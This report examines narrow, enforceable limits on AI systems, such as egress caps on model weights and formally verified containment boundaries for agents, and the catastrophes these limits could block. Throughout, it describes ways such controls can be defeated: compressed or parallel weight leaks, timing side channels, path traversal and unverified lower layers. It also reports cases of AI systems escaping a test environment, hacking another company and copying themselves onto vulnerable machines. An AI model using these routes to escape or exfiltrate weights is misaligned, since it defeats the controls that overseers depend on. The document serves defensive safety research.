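# Narrow, enforceable limits on AI systems: which catastrophes they could block and what risk they leave

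## What a coarse safety guarantee is, and when it blocks a disaster

A coarse safety guarantee is a promise about an AI system that rests on a simple, measurable limit, such as how many bytes may leave a building, how many chips may work on one job, or which computers a program may contact. Someone enforces the limit from outside the system, without working out what the AI means or intends. People are interested in such limits because nobody can currently show that a powerful AI system will behave safely in general, but a few simple limits might still rule out particular disasters.

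Developers mostly judge a model's safety by testing it, but tests can find faults without showing that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, gives the example of ChatGPT. Evaluators spent several months on it, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Testing has since become harder because models can now often detect when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that current methods of mathematical proof cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. It does say that such proofs can address measures that contain an AI. Containers are ordinary engineering,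 which people have long experience of checking.

### Weights, servers, chips and compute

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, which training adjusts over billions or trillions of examples until the model does its task well. The finished weights are the valuable part because anyone who has the file containing them and suitable computers can run the model and strip out its safeguards. The file is very large, at 2 terabytes (TB), or 2,000 gigabytes (GB), for a model with one trillion weights of two bytes each.

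Inference is the use of a model after training, and an inference server is a machine that runs the model for this purpose. It holds a copy of the weights and answers users' requests. Each answer is far smaller than the weights, since a page of plain text takes up only a few kilobytes.

Training and inference both run on specialised AI chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs), which perform many calculations at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 independent experts, describes how the first and most computationally intensive stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. "Compute" means the chips and the infrastructure around them, and sometimes the number of calculations they perform. Training compute is the compute used to make a model.

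### Limits that take no account of meaning

A developer who promises that no more than 100 GB will leave a certain building per day is making a coarse guarantee. An engineer can check it by counting bytes on the outgoing cables, and it can hold even if the model lies constantly. A promise that the model does not deceive is semantic, because it depends on what the model's outputs mean. Checking it would require a definition of deception, a way to find out what the model takes to be true, and some means of covering every conversation it might ever have.

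In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) make much the same distinction for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. Their method covers "boundary-enforceable" properties, which concern the actions an agent sends out and the state of the system around it. It does not cover truthfulness or non-deception. They compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when the operators lose active control, and to the relief valve on a pressure vessel, which opens at a set pressure whatever the cause.

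A byte counter can't distinguish 100 GB of answers to customers from 100 GB of stolen weights. A few kilobytes of text pass under any practical cap, even if they contain instructions for a weapon. The limit is easy to check because it measures very little of what is going on, but for the same reason it can't block harms that depend on what it doesn't measure.

### When a limit blocks a pathway

A catastrophe pathway is a sequence of steps by which an AI system, or someone using one, could cause mass harm. A coarse limit blocks a pathway if it makes one of the steps impossible and leaves no detour. For that, five conditions have to hold:

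1. The pathway needs the step.
2. Every version of the step crosses a place that someone controls.
3. Whoever controls that place can measure the quantity in question.
4. Legitimate use fits under the limit.
5. The limit does not loosen as the AI becomes more capable.

A step can seem more necessary to a disaster than it is. Thieves have to move a model's weights only if they want to run it somewhere else. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues for capping outbound data but acknowledges that intruders could instead run the model where it is already stored, without anyone monitoring their requests. A competitor may not need the weights either, because it could train its own model on the stronger model's outputs, which leave the building as ordinary text. This method is called distillation. An outbound cap might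 therefore block disasters in which someone steals the weights and then misuses them, but it doesn't cover every way of misusing the model.

Physical and software security are needed to ensure that every version of the step crosses a controlled place. A cap on traffic through the network cables doesn't stop an employee from carrying data out on a storage device. Software boundaries can fail too. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported OpenAI's account of an incident in which its AI systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. Any limits that applied only inside that environment could not constrain the systems once they had found another way out.

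Bytes are simple to measure, but computation is harder. Even a seemingly coarse rule, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, requires somebody to decide which calculations belong to the same run. That decision gets harder as developers learn to spread training over several data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this trend has already made many projects less dependent on large, centralised facilities.

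A cap of zero on outbound data would stop all theft over the network, but it would also stop anyone outside from using the model. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post on research into such caps, guesses that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model takes up about 1 TB. If so, a cap just loose enough for customers would let through a whole model's worth of data every day. A commenter put both figures higher, at 1 to 10 TB, with the text counted per data centre, and the post's author largely agreed. Both estimates are rough, but both put a day's ordinary traffic and the model's weights at similar sizes, which is why so much of the work on outbound caps goes into shrinking the ordinary traffic.

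Coarse limits are attractive because they can hold however capable the adversary or the AI becomes. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) write in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an adversary cannot steal more than 10 GB of anything, by any method. Moon and Varshney likewise argue that their guarantee depends on whether the containment software matches its specification, which does not change when the AI improves.

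That is right about the count, but greater capability can weaken a limit in other ways. A more capable AI is presumably better at finding gaps in the boundary, and it may also do more with whatever the cap allows. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who shrink the weights before sending them, so that the same number of bytes carries more of the model. Small models are also improving. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could copy weights to other, vulnerable machines and start the copy running there. A model with 27 billion weights, using a single AI chip, succeeded in 33% of attempts, while a model with 122 billion weights from the previous version of the same family succeeded in 6–19%. A limit that relies on dangerous models being big may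 therefore protect less each year, even if it is never broken.

Three pathways are the usual candidates for coarse limits. Weight theft is the removal of a model's weights by an intruder, an insider or the model itself. Autonomous replication means an AI system running and multiplying copies of itself on computers that no responsible party controls. Unauthorised large-scale computation is a training run, or the mass use of a model, that breaks a law, a licence or an agreement between states. For this last one the proposed limits sit partly in the hardware: Casper and colleagues describe functions built into chips that could produce trustworthy statements about who is running what, where and how much. Here is what each condition would require of the three:

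| Condition | Weight theft | Autonomous replication | Unauthorised large-scale computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary step | A very large file leaves the data centre | A copy finds a computer that can run it | Many AI chips work on one job for a long time |
| Controlled place | Outbound cables, and the doors | Network links out of the AI's environment, and the computers that could host a copy | The chips, or the data centres that house them |
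| Quantity to measure | Bytes sent per day | Connections made and computing power used | Who runs what, where and how much |
| Legitimate use that must fit | Answers to customers, and maintenance traffic | Agents' normal work on the web and on rented servers | Permitted training and everyday inference |
| What must stay true as AI improves | The weights remain too big to slip out under the cap | Copies still need hardware that they cannot easily obtain | Dangerous computation still takes many chips, and nobody can quietly disable the limit |

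### Blocking, delaying and detecting

People who propose these limits do not always mean that the disaster becomes impossible. If the 2 TB model sits behind a cap of 100 GB a day, an intruder who seizes all the outbound capacity needs 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 days to get the weights out. The cap delays the theft but does not block it. To block it, the developer would have to keep total outbound data below 2 TB over the model's whole working life. For a model in service for a year, that means less than about 5.5 GB a day.

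Redwood Research's post gives about a 25% chance that a cap could, fairly cheaply, make theft impossible for anyone who does not also get past the data centre's physical security. It gives about a 60% chance that serious effort on caps and compression would be a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee. These are guesses from 2024 by someone who claims no expertise in security, but it makes sense that the second is higher, since delaying theft is much easier than blocking it.

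A 20-day delay blocks the theft only if the defenders notice it and cut the connection within that time. Most practical schemes therefore also rely on detection, which the cap makes easier by forcing the attacker to choose between speed and stealth. An intruder who takes the full 100 GB a day crowds out the customers, who will complain. One who can hide only 5 GB a day in the normal traffic needs 400 days. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* notes an exception, which is a cap loose enough for the entire model to leave in one operation, before anyone can respond to the alarm.

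Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (2025) describes systems that can block suspicious outbound traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft of model weights. The company expected to reach, over time, outbound limits so low that even an attacker who had already compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. This claim relies on delay and detection together, and it is more modest than the 10 GB argument might suggest.

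Late detection does more harm on some pathways than on others. Once weights are publicly available, nobody can recall every copy, so an alarm after a theft and a leak mostly helps people prepare. In the replication scheme that Air and colleagues tested, a successful copy can repeat the process against a new machine, so every day without an alarm may mean more copies to find. Late detection does less harm with a large training run, which takes weeks or months, because inspectors who learn of it halfway through can still stop it before there is a finished model.

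Researchers disagree about how much of the overall danger such limits remove. Moon and Varshney hold that the gravest failures of AI agents, including stolen weights, irreversible financial transactions and tampering with monitoring systems, all require the agent to cross a boundary, and that a limit at the boundary works however capable the agent is. On this view, a few enforceable limits remove a large share of the risk even while the harder problem of understanding AI remains unsolved. Sceptics reply that the dangerous routes avoid the boundary. An AI can manipulate people through the text it is supposed to send, and intruders can use a model without taking its weights. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone may download, are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and a cap on outbound data cannot contain a file that is already public. Moon and Varshney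 themselves say that containment is not a complete safety solution. Past incidents do not settle the disagreement, because as of December 2025 no case of weight theft had been publicly confirmed. A cap on outbound data looks very valuable to someone who worries about theft of the strongest unreleased model, but nearly irrelevant to someone who expects the harm to come from a free model that is a year older.

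## Proving that a boundary holds whatever the AI does

A language model on its own only produces text. For an agent to open a file or send a message, ordinary software has to read that text, identify the action it specifies and carry it out. Developers call this software an agentic framework. Moon and Varshney propose proofs about the framework that make no assumptions about the AI's abilities or motives.

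The framework is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks mathematical proofs about code. The AI is represented by a function with no body, which specialists call a havoc oracle. Its output is declared only to be an action. Because the verifier has no information about which action the function will return, it accepts a proof only if the proof works for every action of that type. The same proof therefore covers a brilliant schemer, a broken model and a random number generator, since each just produces a sequence of actions.

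Formally, a boundary-enforceable property, the kind that the method covers, is a condition on a single step of the system:

P(s, a, e, s′)

Here s is the state of the system before the step, a is the action the AI requests, e is the event the framework actually produces at the boundary, and s′ is the state afterwards. This form can express "the agent reads no file outside this folder" but not "the agent summarises the files honestly".

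### An agent that may read one folder

Suppose an agent may read files only inside the folder /work. The AI can request one type of action, Read(p), where p is any file path. The framework can produce two events: FileRead(p), which opens the file, or Nothing. The state is the list of files read so far. The policy P is that if the event e is FileRead(p), then p lies inside /work.

If p lies inside /work, the framework produces FileRead(p) and adds p to the list. Otherwise it produces Nothing and leaves the list unchanged. If the AI requests /work/notes.txt, then /home/keys.txt, then /work/plan.txt, the events are FileRead(/work/notes.txt), Nothing and FileRead(/work/plan.txt).

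Checking one step is enough to prove the policy for every possible sequence of requests. Either p lies inside the folder, so the event is a permitted read and P holds, or p lies outside, so the event is Nothing and P holds because there was no read. Each step is therefore safe whatever came before it and whatever the AI's reason for choosing p, so a run of any length is also safe.

The guarantee depends on what "inside" the folder means. In Moon and Varshney's proof, the folder rule tests whether the path starts with the name of the permitted folder. A test that only compared characters would accept /work-private/keys.txt, which is in a different folder. It would also accept /work/../home/keys.txt, where the two dots mean "go up one level". The proof would still be valid, because every path the agent read would start with the right characters. To prevent this, something has to convert each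 path into the file's true location before the test. This weakness is called path traversal, and a proof can rule it out if someone states the requirement. A newsletter, *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), describes a prototype that generates Dafny code with a proof that the code avoids one common form of the weakness.

### The theorem

The folder argument is about a rule on paper, but an agent runs on actual software. Moon and Varshney's theorem connects the two by relating an abstract specification, which has a policy P, to a detailed model of the program, which has a policy Q that restates P in the program's terms. The theorem has two assumptions.

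1. The specification is safe for every AI. For any sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, every step of the specification satisfies P(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁).
2. The program refines the specification. Their starting states match. Whenever their states match and the program takes a step on some action, the specification can take a step on the same action, with a matching event, and end in a matching state. If the specification's step satisfies P, the program's step satisfies Q.

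The conclusion is that every step of the program satisfies Q, whichever AI is choosing the actions.

The proof applies to any AI and any run of the program that it brings about. The starting states match, so each step of the program can be matched in turn by a step of the specification that uses the same action. Together these steps form a complete run of the specification with exactly the actions the AI chose. By the first assumption, every run of the specification is safe, so this one is too. By the second assumption, each corresponding step of the program is therefore also safe.

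The theorem applies to the real world only under a further condition, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity: everything the agent can do to the outside must pass through the modelled interface. They list three ways a deployed system could still fail. The program might not match its specification, in which case Dafny rejects the proof. The policy might leave out something people care about, or an effect might reach the world by a route missing from the model. Dafny detects neither of these last two failures.

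Even the detailed model of the program is a description in Dafny, which a compiler turns into Python. Keeping such descriptions consistent with working code is generally hard. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. The system exists as a paper, a protocol in the proof language Lean, and working code, but its developers do not promise that all three agree, so someone has to read the formal statements and check.

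### PocketFlow and a rule that applied to nothing

Moon and Varshney tried their method on PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. The version they verified accepts four types of action. The proof establishes three invariants, meaning statements that remain true after every step:

- Every file the agent has read is under the permitted folder.
- Every tool it has called is on an approved list.
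- The number of steps has not passed a fixed maximum.

Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, which means relying on one AI to constrain another. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model that wrote it hallucinates. But a proof can pass the checker even if the statement it proves isn't the one people wanted.

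Moon and Varshney therefore added safeguards for the statements. The model that writes the safety property does not see the framework's code, so it cannot restate what the code already does as a rule. Each specification also has to pass three automatic checks. The file must be valid Dafny, and verification must fail both when the pipeline removes the proof's content and when it inserts a plausible error into the proof.

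They made four runs using two small agents, with the code either hidden from the rule-writing model or visible to it. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's program. They also fed the compiled Python a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

However, one of the specifications for the second agent passed all three checks and the final verification even though none of its rules covered the documents the agent was reading. The agent looked up documents from an approved list, but the template for the safety rules had entries only for file paths and tool calls. When the model could not see the code, it treated each document lookup as a tool call and checked it against the approved list, which gave a mislabelled but meaningful rule. When it could see the code, it left that list empty because the agent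 had no tool calls of the expected kind. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then vacuously true, meaning that it held only because there were no tool calls.

This happened in the setting that Moon and Varshney advise against. They propose requiring that each rule have something to apply to, which would catch an empty list but would not obviously catch a rule that covers only some of the agent's reads. Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who lead the verification company Proofcraft, have warned that specifications written by AI can create a false sense of security. PocketFlow is a small example of this, and someone found the problem there only by reading the specifications.

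### What lies beneath the interface

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Moon and Varshney's trusted base excludes the AI but includes the policy, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and the code that converts the AI's raw text into typed actions. No proof covers that conversion code, even though it is the first software to process whatever the AI writes. The theorem also doesn't cover the Python interpreter, the operating system or the hardware, and a fault in any of them could let the AI bypass the interface.

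Such faults are common. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) used AI agents to translate the standard Python interpreter into Lean. With 16% done, the work had produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs could crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Ordinary Python code triggers these bugs, so an agent that can send only file paths and tool names would probably struggle to trigger most of them.

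Sometimes data alone may be enough to trigger a bug in code outside the proof. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes feeding generated inputs to a verified version of the zlib compression library and finding a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The overflow was in the Lean runtime, the unverified software on which the verified program ran. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* covers nine years of use of the verified cryptography library HACL\*. The developers twice found bugs in the specifications, but more often users found bugs in the library's few unverified C routines, which total 1,800 lines beside 135,000 lines of generated code.

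The deeper layers have faults too. Moon and Varshney cite a flaw in the Linux kernel that let ordinary users gain full control and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports new flaws in macOS, in the Rust compiler and in the part of Linux that vets small programs before they run inside the kernel. Another flaw, in Caliptra, could have allowed unverified software to run, although this component is supposed to ensure that a chip starts up with genuine software.

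The same tests are relevant to Moon and Varshney's claim that their guarantee does not weaken as AI improves. Anthropic gave its models the source code of programs containing 21 known bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement could come from memory, since the newer models recalled many of the older bugs. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the scores were zero, one and five. The theorem holds however capable the agent is, but it assumes effect exclusivity across millions of lines of unverified code, and an AI that is better at finding bugs is more likely to discover where that assumption is false. Defenders can run the same searches first. Moon and Varshney also recommend putting the verified framework inside a conventional sandbox that confines the whole program, which makes an escape harder but does not extend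 the proof.

Even a system without bugs can leak information through a side channel, which is something that the model of the system leaves out, such as how long an operation takes. An agent allowed to read any file in one folder could in principle signal to another program on the same machine by varying the timing of its reads, and every read would comply with the policy. Moon and Varshney's model does not represent timing, programs running at the same time, or hardware faults.

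### Narrow and wide interfaces

Suppose the designer of the folder agent adds an action, RunCommand(text), which passes any command to the operating system's shell. The framework can still prove that it opens files only inside /work, but the shell can also open files, and the framework can detect only that a command ran. To restore the guarantee, it would have to work out in advance what an arbitrary program will do, and no method can do that for every program. Moon and Varshney accept that a general-purpose shell makes the guarantee empty in this way. Any protection that remains is only as strong as the limits on the shell itself.

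An approved list of tools can hide the same problem. PocketFlow's second invariant establishes that the agent called only listed tools, but not what those tools do. If one of them runs code or sends email, the proof adds little. This is a problem for containing the agents that companies actually use, since much of a coding agent's value comes from being able to run whatever commands it needs. Moon and Varshney respond that designers should choose narrower interfaces. Each new type of action also adds cases to the proof, and they have not yet tried the method on a large framework such as LangChain, which could require dozens of cases.

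Interfaces also tend to expose more than their designers believe. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes Claude's review of 25 open-source projects. Eleven were meant to restrict some functions to logged-in users, and all eleven contained code that people could reach without logging in. In 94 cases, a combination of settings turned off a security control without warning.

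In OpenSSH, for example, a standard program for logging in to remote computers, strangers could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code even where administrators had excluded the feature. The maintainers' first repair left two gaps, but after further changes, the amount of code strangers could reach in a default build fell by about a fifth. Anthropic could help make the program safer without finding a vulnerability in that code, because narrowing an interface helps even if no one has proved anything about it. Such gaps appeared even in these mature projects, whose developers had already decided what outsiders should be able to reach, so a designer who writes down an interface from memory will quite likely leave something out.

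### How much software people can now verify

Much depends on the layers underneath, so it matters how many of them could have their own proofs. The best-known verified program of this kind is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took 20 person-years and runs to 200,000 lines.

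The seL4 project states that its proofs show the compiled kernel does only what its specification describes and prevents programs from changing or reading data without permission. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026) completed the last of these proofs for 64-bit Arm processors, which covers reading data.

The original proof (Klein 2009) assumed that the compiler was correct. Later work removed that assumption for some processors by checking the compiled code directly. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, which include the correctness of about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware itself. The proof about secrecy does not cover leaks through timing.

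The seL4 proofs assume that any device with direct memory access, meaning it can read or write memory without going through the main processor, is absent or behaves properly. This is probably their most troublesome assumption for AI. AI chips and network cards normally move data through direct memory access, so on an AI server the assumption covers the most important hardware in the machine.

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines, and the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source code (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

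OSS-Fuzz uses small test programs to feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs in the hope of making it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes, rather than a sample, for 239 of these programs. Each one exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. This holds for a version of each program compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. It also assumes that Linux behaves as the researchers modelled it. Rocq, an established proof checker, verified the results. In some cases Claude had to repair bugs in the library first.

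A compression library could satisfy all this and still return the wrong data, or crash when another program calls it in a way that the test does not. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does the right thing, while these proofs show only that certain programs avoid a certain class of errors. Comparing 20 person-years for one kernel with a few weeks for 123 libraries therefore doesn't show that verification has become thousands of times easier. A longer proof isn't necessarily a stronger one either, since 180 million lines over 239 test programs is about 750,000 lines each, more than three times the figure for all of seL4.

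Still, the absence of memory errors matters a lot at a boundary. Such errors are a well-known way for hostile data to take control of the program that reads it, and the unverified code that reads an AI's raw output is exposed to this danger.

Stronger properties are also becoming feasible to prove. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a proof that the compiled encryption code used by the Signal messaging app matches its specification. AI agents wrote most of the proof, including 5.3 million lines of Lean about individual machine instructions, and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. Kaashoek (2026) presents proofs for every function of xv6, a small kernel, running on eight processor cores alongside a disk controller that accesses memory directly. These proofs don't assume that the compiler is correct,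 though they still rely on the model of the RISC-V machine.

Nobody has yet joined such pieces into a fully verified stack beneath a working AI agent, and the drivers for AI chips would be especially hard to verify. A boundary with a simpler job has far less code to prove correct. For example, a device that counts the bytes leaving a data centre and closes the link at a fixed total doesn't have to interpret actions, resolve file paths or run Python.

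## Capping outbound data so that model weights cannot leave

Engineers call outbound traffic "egress" and a hard limit on it an "egress cap". The cap is built into the link out of the building, so it holds even if intruders control every server inside.

The shortest possible theft, in days, takes

T = S ÷ R

where S is the size of the weights and R is the most data that can leave per day. Data centres commonly have links that carry 100 gigabits per second, and one of these could move a 2 TB model in 160 seconds. A link that carries 100 GB a day runs at about 9 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, and the same theft takes 20 days.

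R has to include every route out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which each of 10,000 servers leaks one ten-thousandth of the weights, or 200 MB for a 2 TB model. If a cap of 1 GB a day applied to each server rather than to the whole building, all the weights could leave in under five hours.

The same problem arises when several data centres hold copies of the model. If there are ten and each may send out 100 GB a day, intruders who get into all ten need only two days to copy out the weights. Developers do host their models in multiple data centres. In February 2026, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6 as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own.

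S can change too, because thieves may settle for a compressed copy of the weights.

### Two data centres and a slow cable

Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 post for Redwood Research sets out a design with an inner data centre, which holds the weights, and an outer one, which deals with customers. A question goes through four steps:

1. The outer data centre receives the question, gives it an ID number and passes both inward.
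2. The inner data centre runs the model and produces an answer.
3. It compresses the answer and sends it out over the capped link with the ID number.
4. The outer data centre expands the answer and sends it to the customer.

The compression relies on a second, weaker model whose theft would not matter much. Both data centres have a copy, so the inner one needs to send only the information that corrects the weaker model's predictions. The question never has to cross the link outward, which saves a lot of outbound data because models probably read much more text than they write. Rejected drafts and most of the model's private reasoning can also stay inside. The company's own researchers, who may be heavy users, could work in an intermediate zone next to the inner data centre, with its own cap on data sent to the outside world.

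Redwood Research suggests a building with thick concrete walls and a single entrance for people, power and data cables. A Faraday cage, a conductive enclosure, would block radio signals. Splitters on the outgoing fibre-optic cable would send copies of the light to several independent meters. Some of these meters should come from an unusual manufacturing process, so that a backdoor hidden in common hardware can't corrupt all of them. The meters need no internet connection, since each can show its total on a screen for staff to read.

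A meter only measures how much data has left, so the design also calls for a cable that physically can't carry data quickly. Stealing the weights would then take a long time even if every meter failed.

Counting bytes misses information carried by the timing of messages. If a message can leave in any of 1,024 time slots, an intruder can convey 10 bits that the byte counter will not record by choosing the slot. Redwood Research's post suggests that engineers could make this leak negligible, but might have to keep intruders out of the computers that operate the cable. Those computers would then be part of the trusted base, along with the meters. Sending messages on a fixed schedule would presumably remove much of the leak.

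Another problem is the header, the addressing information that networks attach to every message. Under the post's most optimistic assumptions, a batch of the next ten tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for each of 128 conversations would take little more than 100 bits. A standard internet header is longer than that. The developer might therefore have to write its own network protocol, or at least prevent intruders from hiding data in the headers.

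### Will the answers fit under the cap?

Redwood Research's estimate of the odds that a cap can block theft, or at least usefully delay it, depends mainly on how much text a model writes over its life compared with the size of its weights.

The post's argument for a favourable ratio starts from a rule of thumb that developers get the most capability for their money by training on about 20 tokens per weight. A company that expected a model to process vastly more tokens in use than in training would do better to spend more on training. The post's guess is therefore that the best model will process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps many fewer. The post concludes that the number of tokens might be similar to the number of weights.

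That conclusion is at the optimistic end of its range. At 100 times the training data, the model would process 2,000 tokens for every weight. Even if nine-tenths of those were input, it would write 200 tokens per weight. Compressed to 0.1 bit per token, the rate hoped for in the post, this text would take up 2.5 bytes per weight, compared with about two for the weight itself.

Redwood Research also worked through an example for GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Redwood assumed that GPT-4's weights took up 1 TB and that each new generation would have ten times as many weights, which gives 100 TB for GPT-6. It then imagined the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people. That is 800 trillion tokens, or 10 TB at 0.1 bit per token. If the company allowed only that much data out over the model's whole life, an intruder who seized all of it would get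 a tenth of the weights.

A second estimate in the post started from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. It assumed that GPT-4 produced a tenth of these and that volume would grow tenfold per generation, so GPT-6 would produce about 200 trillion tokens in six months, or 1.1 trillion a day. This guess has held up fairly well. OpenAI's service for software developers handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. If a tenth of them were output, the service produced about 0.9 trillion a day, though this figure covers several models and leaves out ChatGPT.

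The guess about size has proved less accurate. In February 2026, Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte", which suggests a few terabytes rather than 100. The table below repeats the calculation with an illustrative 3 TB model and the lower estimate of text.

| | 2024 example | With a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 100 TB | 3 TB |
| Text written | 800 trillion tokens | 200 trillion tokens in six months |
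| Text at 0.1 bit per token | 10 TB | 2.5 TB |
| Text at 2 bytes per token | 1,600 TB | 400 TB |

In the second column, the compressed text takes up almost as much space as the model. A cap just high enough for that text would allow about 14 GB a day, so stealing the model would take at least seven months. Without compression, the cap would have to allow about 2.2 TB a day, and the model could be stolen in a day and a half.

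The figure of 0.1 bit per token is also a hope, and the post's small experiment did not reach it. A cap therefore probably can't rule out theft of a popular model. It looks much more promising for a large model with few users, such as one a company keeps for its own research.

### Three speeds of theft

If the cap only delays a theft, its value depends on what the defenders do with the time. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds:

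- A fast theft finishes before any person can intervene.
- An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, so a security team has a chance to notice and stop it.
- A slow theft takes months or years, by which time the stolen model may have lost its value.

A cap on outbound data delays a fast theft of model weights, but not enough to make it slow. For that, the developer also has to keep intruders from using most of the allowance, usually by detecting the attempt. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that checking the model's answers for hidden data could stretch a one-day theft to more than 200 days.

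Whether 20 days is long enough depends on how quickly a company notices that something is wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary on the company's own report, describes an incident in which contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had by then been reachable for about two weeks. The contractors did not access any weights, but intruders sending out 100 GB a day for those two weeks would have taken 1.4 TB, which is most of a 2 TB model.

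The same commentary describes a much longer failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting disabled the filters for dangerous biology on all traffic from vendors who supplied human feedback, along with the logging of anything the filters would have flagged. This shows that a safeguard can be off for 11 months without anyone at a safety-conscious company noticing. The same could happen to an outbound cap, so it needs independent meters.

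Even with working meters, someone has to decide when the evidence justifies cutting off paying customers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring techniques from ordinary business computing may not be feasible at the data rates of AI systems, and that the cost of idle chips complicates decisions about containment. False alarms make the decision harder. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested an earlier rule for checking answers as a simple alarm, and it missed one of the test attacks and went off on nearly every stream of harmless traffic. A low cap should help somewhat, since it leaves less traffic to inspect.

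Redwood Research proposes making slow thefts harder by regularly shuffling the weights. Reordering a network's neurons does not affect its answers if all the connections are reordered to match. A thief who copied one part before a shuffle and another after it would have pieces that did not fit together. To use them, the thief would have to work out how the order had changed or send out extra data.

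The argument that slow theft may not matter is mainly economic, because a competitor gains little from last year's model. But a model that could help someone build a weapon last year can still do so today. Slow theft adds little to that danger if freely available models have caught up in the meantime, as the estimate by Casper and colleagues suggests they might, but the danger remains.

### Attackers of different strength

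Companies have to decide which thieves they are defending against. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a framework for securing model weights. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers mapped 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels. Rinberg and colleagues summarise the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop:

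- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** leading state-level hacking organisations in most of their standard operations.
- **SL5:** the most capable of these organisations in most of their top-priority operations.

Anthropic's protections are probably closest to SL3. In May 2025, the company introduced what it called preliminary egress controls, one of more than 100 new security measures. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes many of the other measures as established practice and the egress controls as more unusual and experimental. Setting up the controls was useful in itself because it forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. The company also saw them as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection,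 in case it eventually had to keep weights on one.

In February 2026 Anthropic listed the cap first among ten notable controls, but claimed only that it makes large thefts slower and easier to detect. Anthropic also called the controls "network-level restrictions". This might mean settings in network equipment, which a skilled enough intruder could change, rather than a cable that can't carry data quickly.

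Outsiders can't calculate T for Anthropic's models because the company's public descriptions of the cap don't give a rate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still lists the cap among ten controls, but the company redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Some secrecy is justified because a thief who knew the alarm threshold could stay just below it, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the cap is strong or token.

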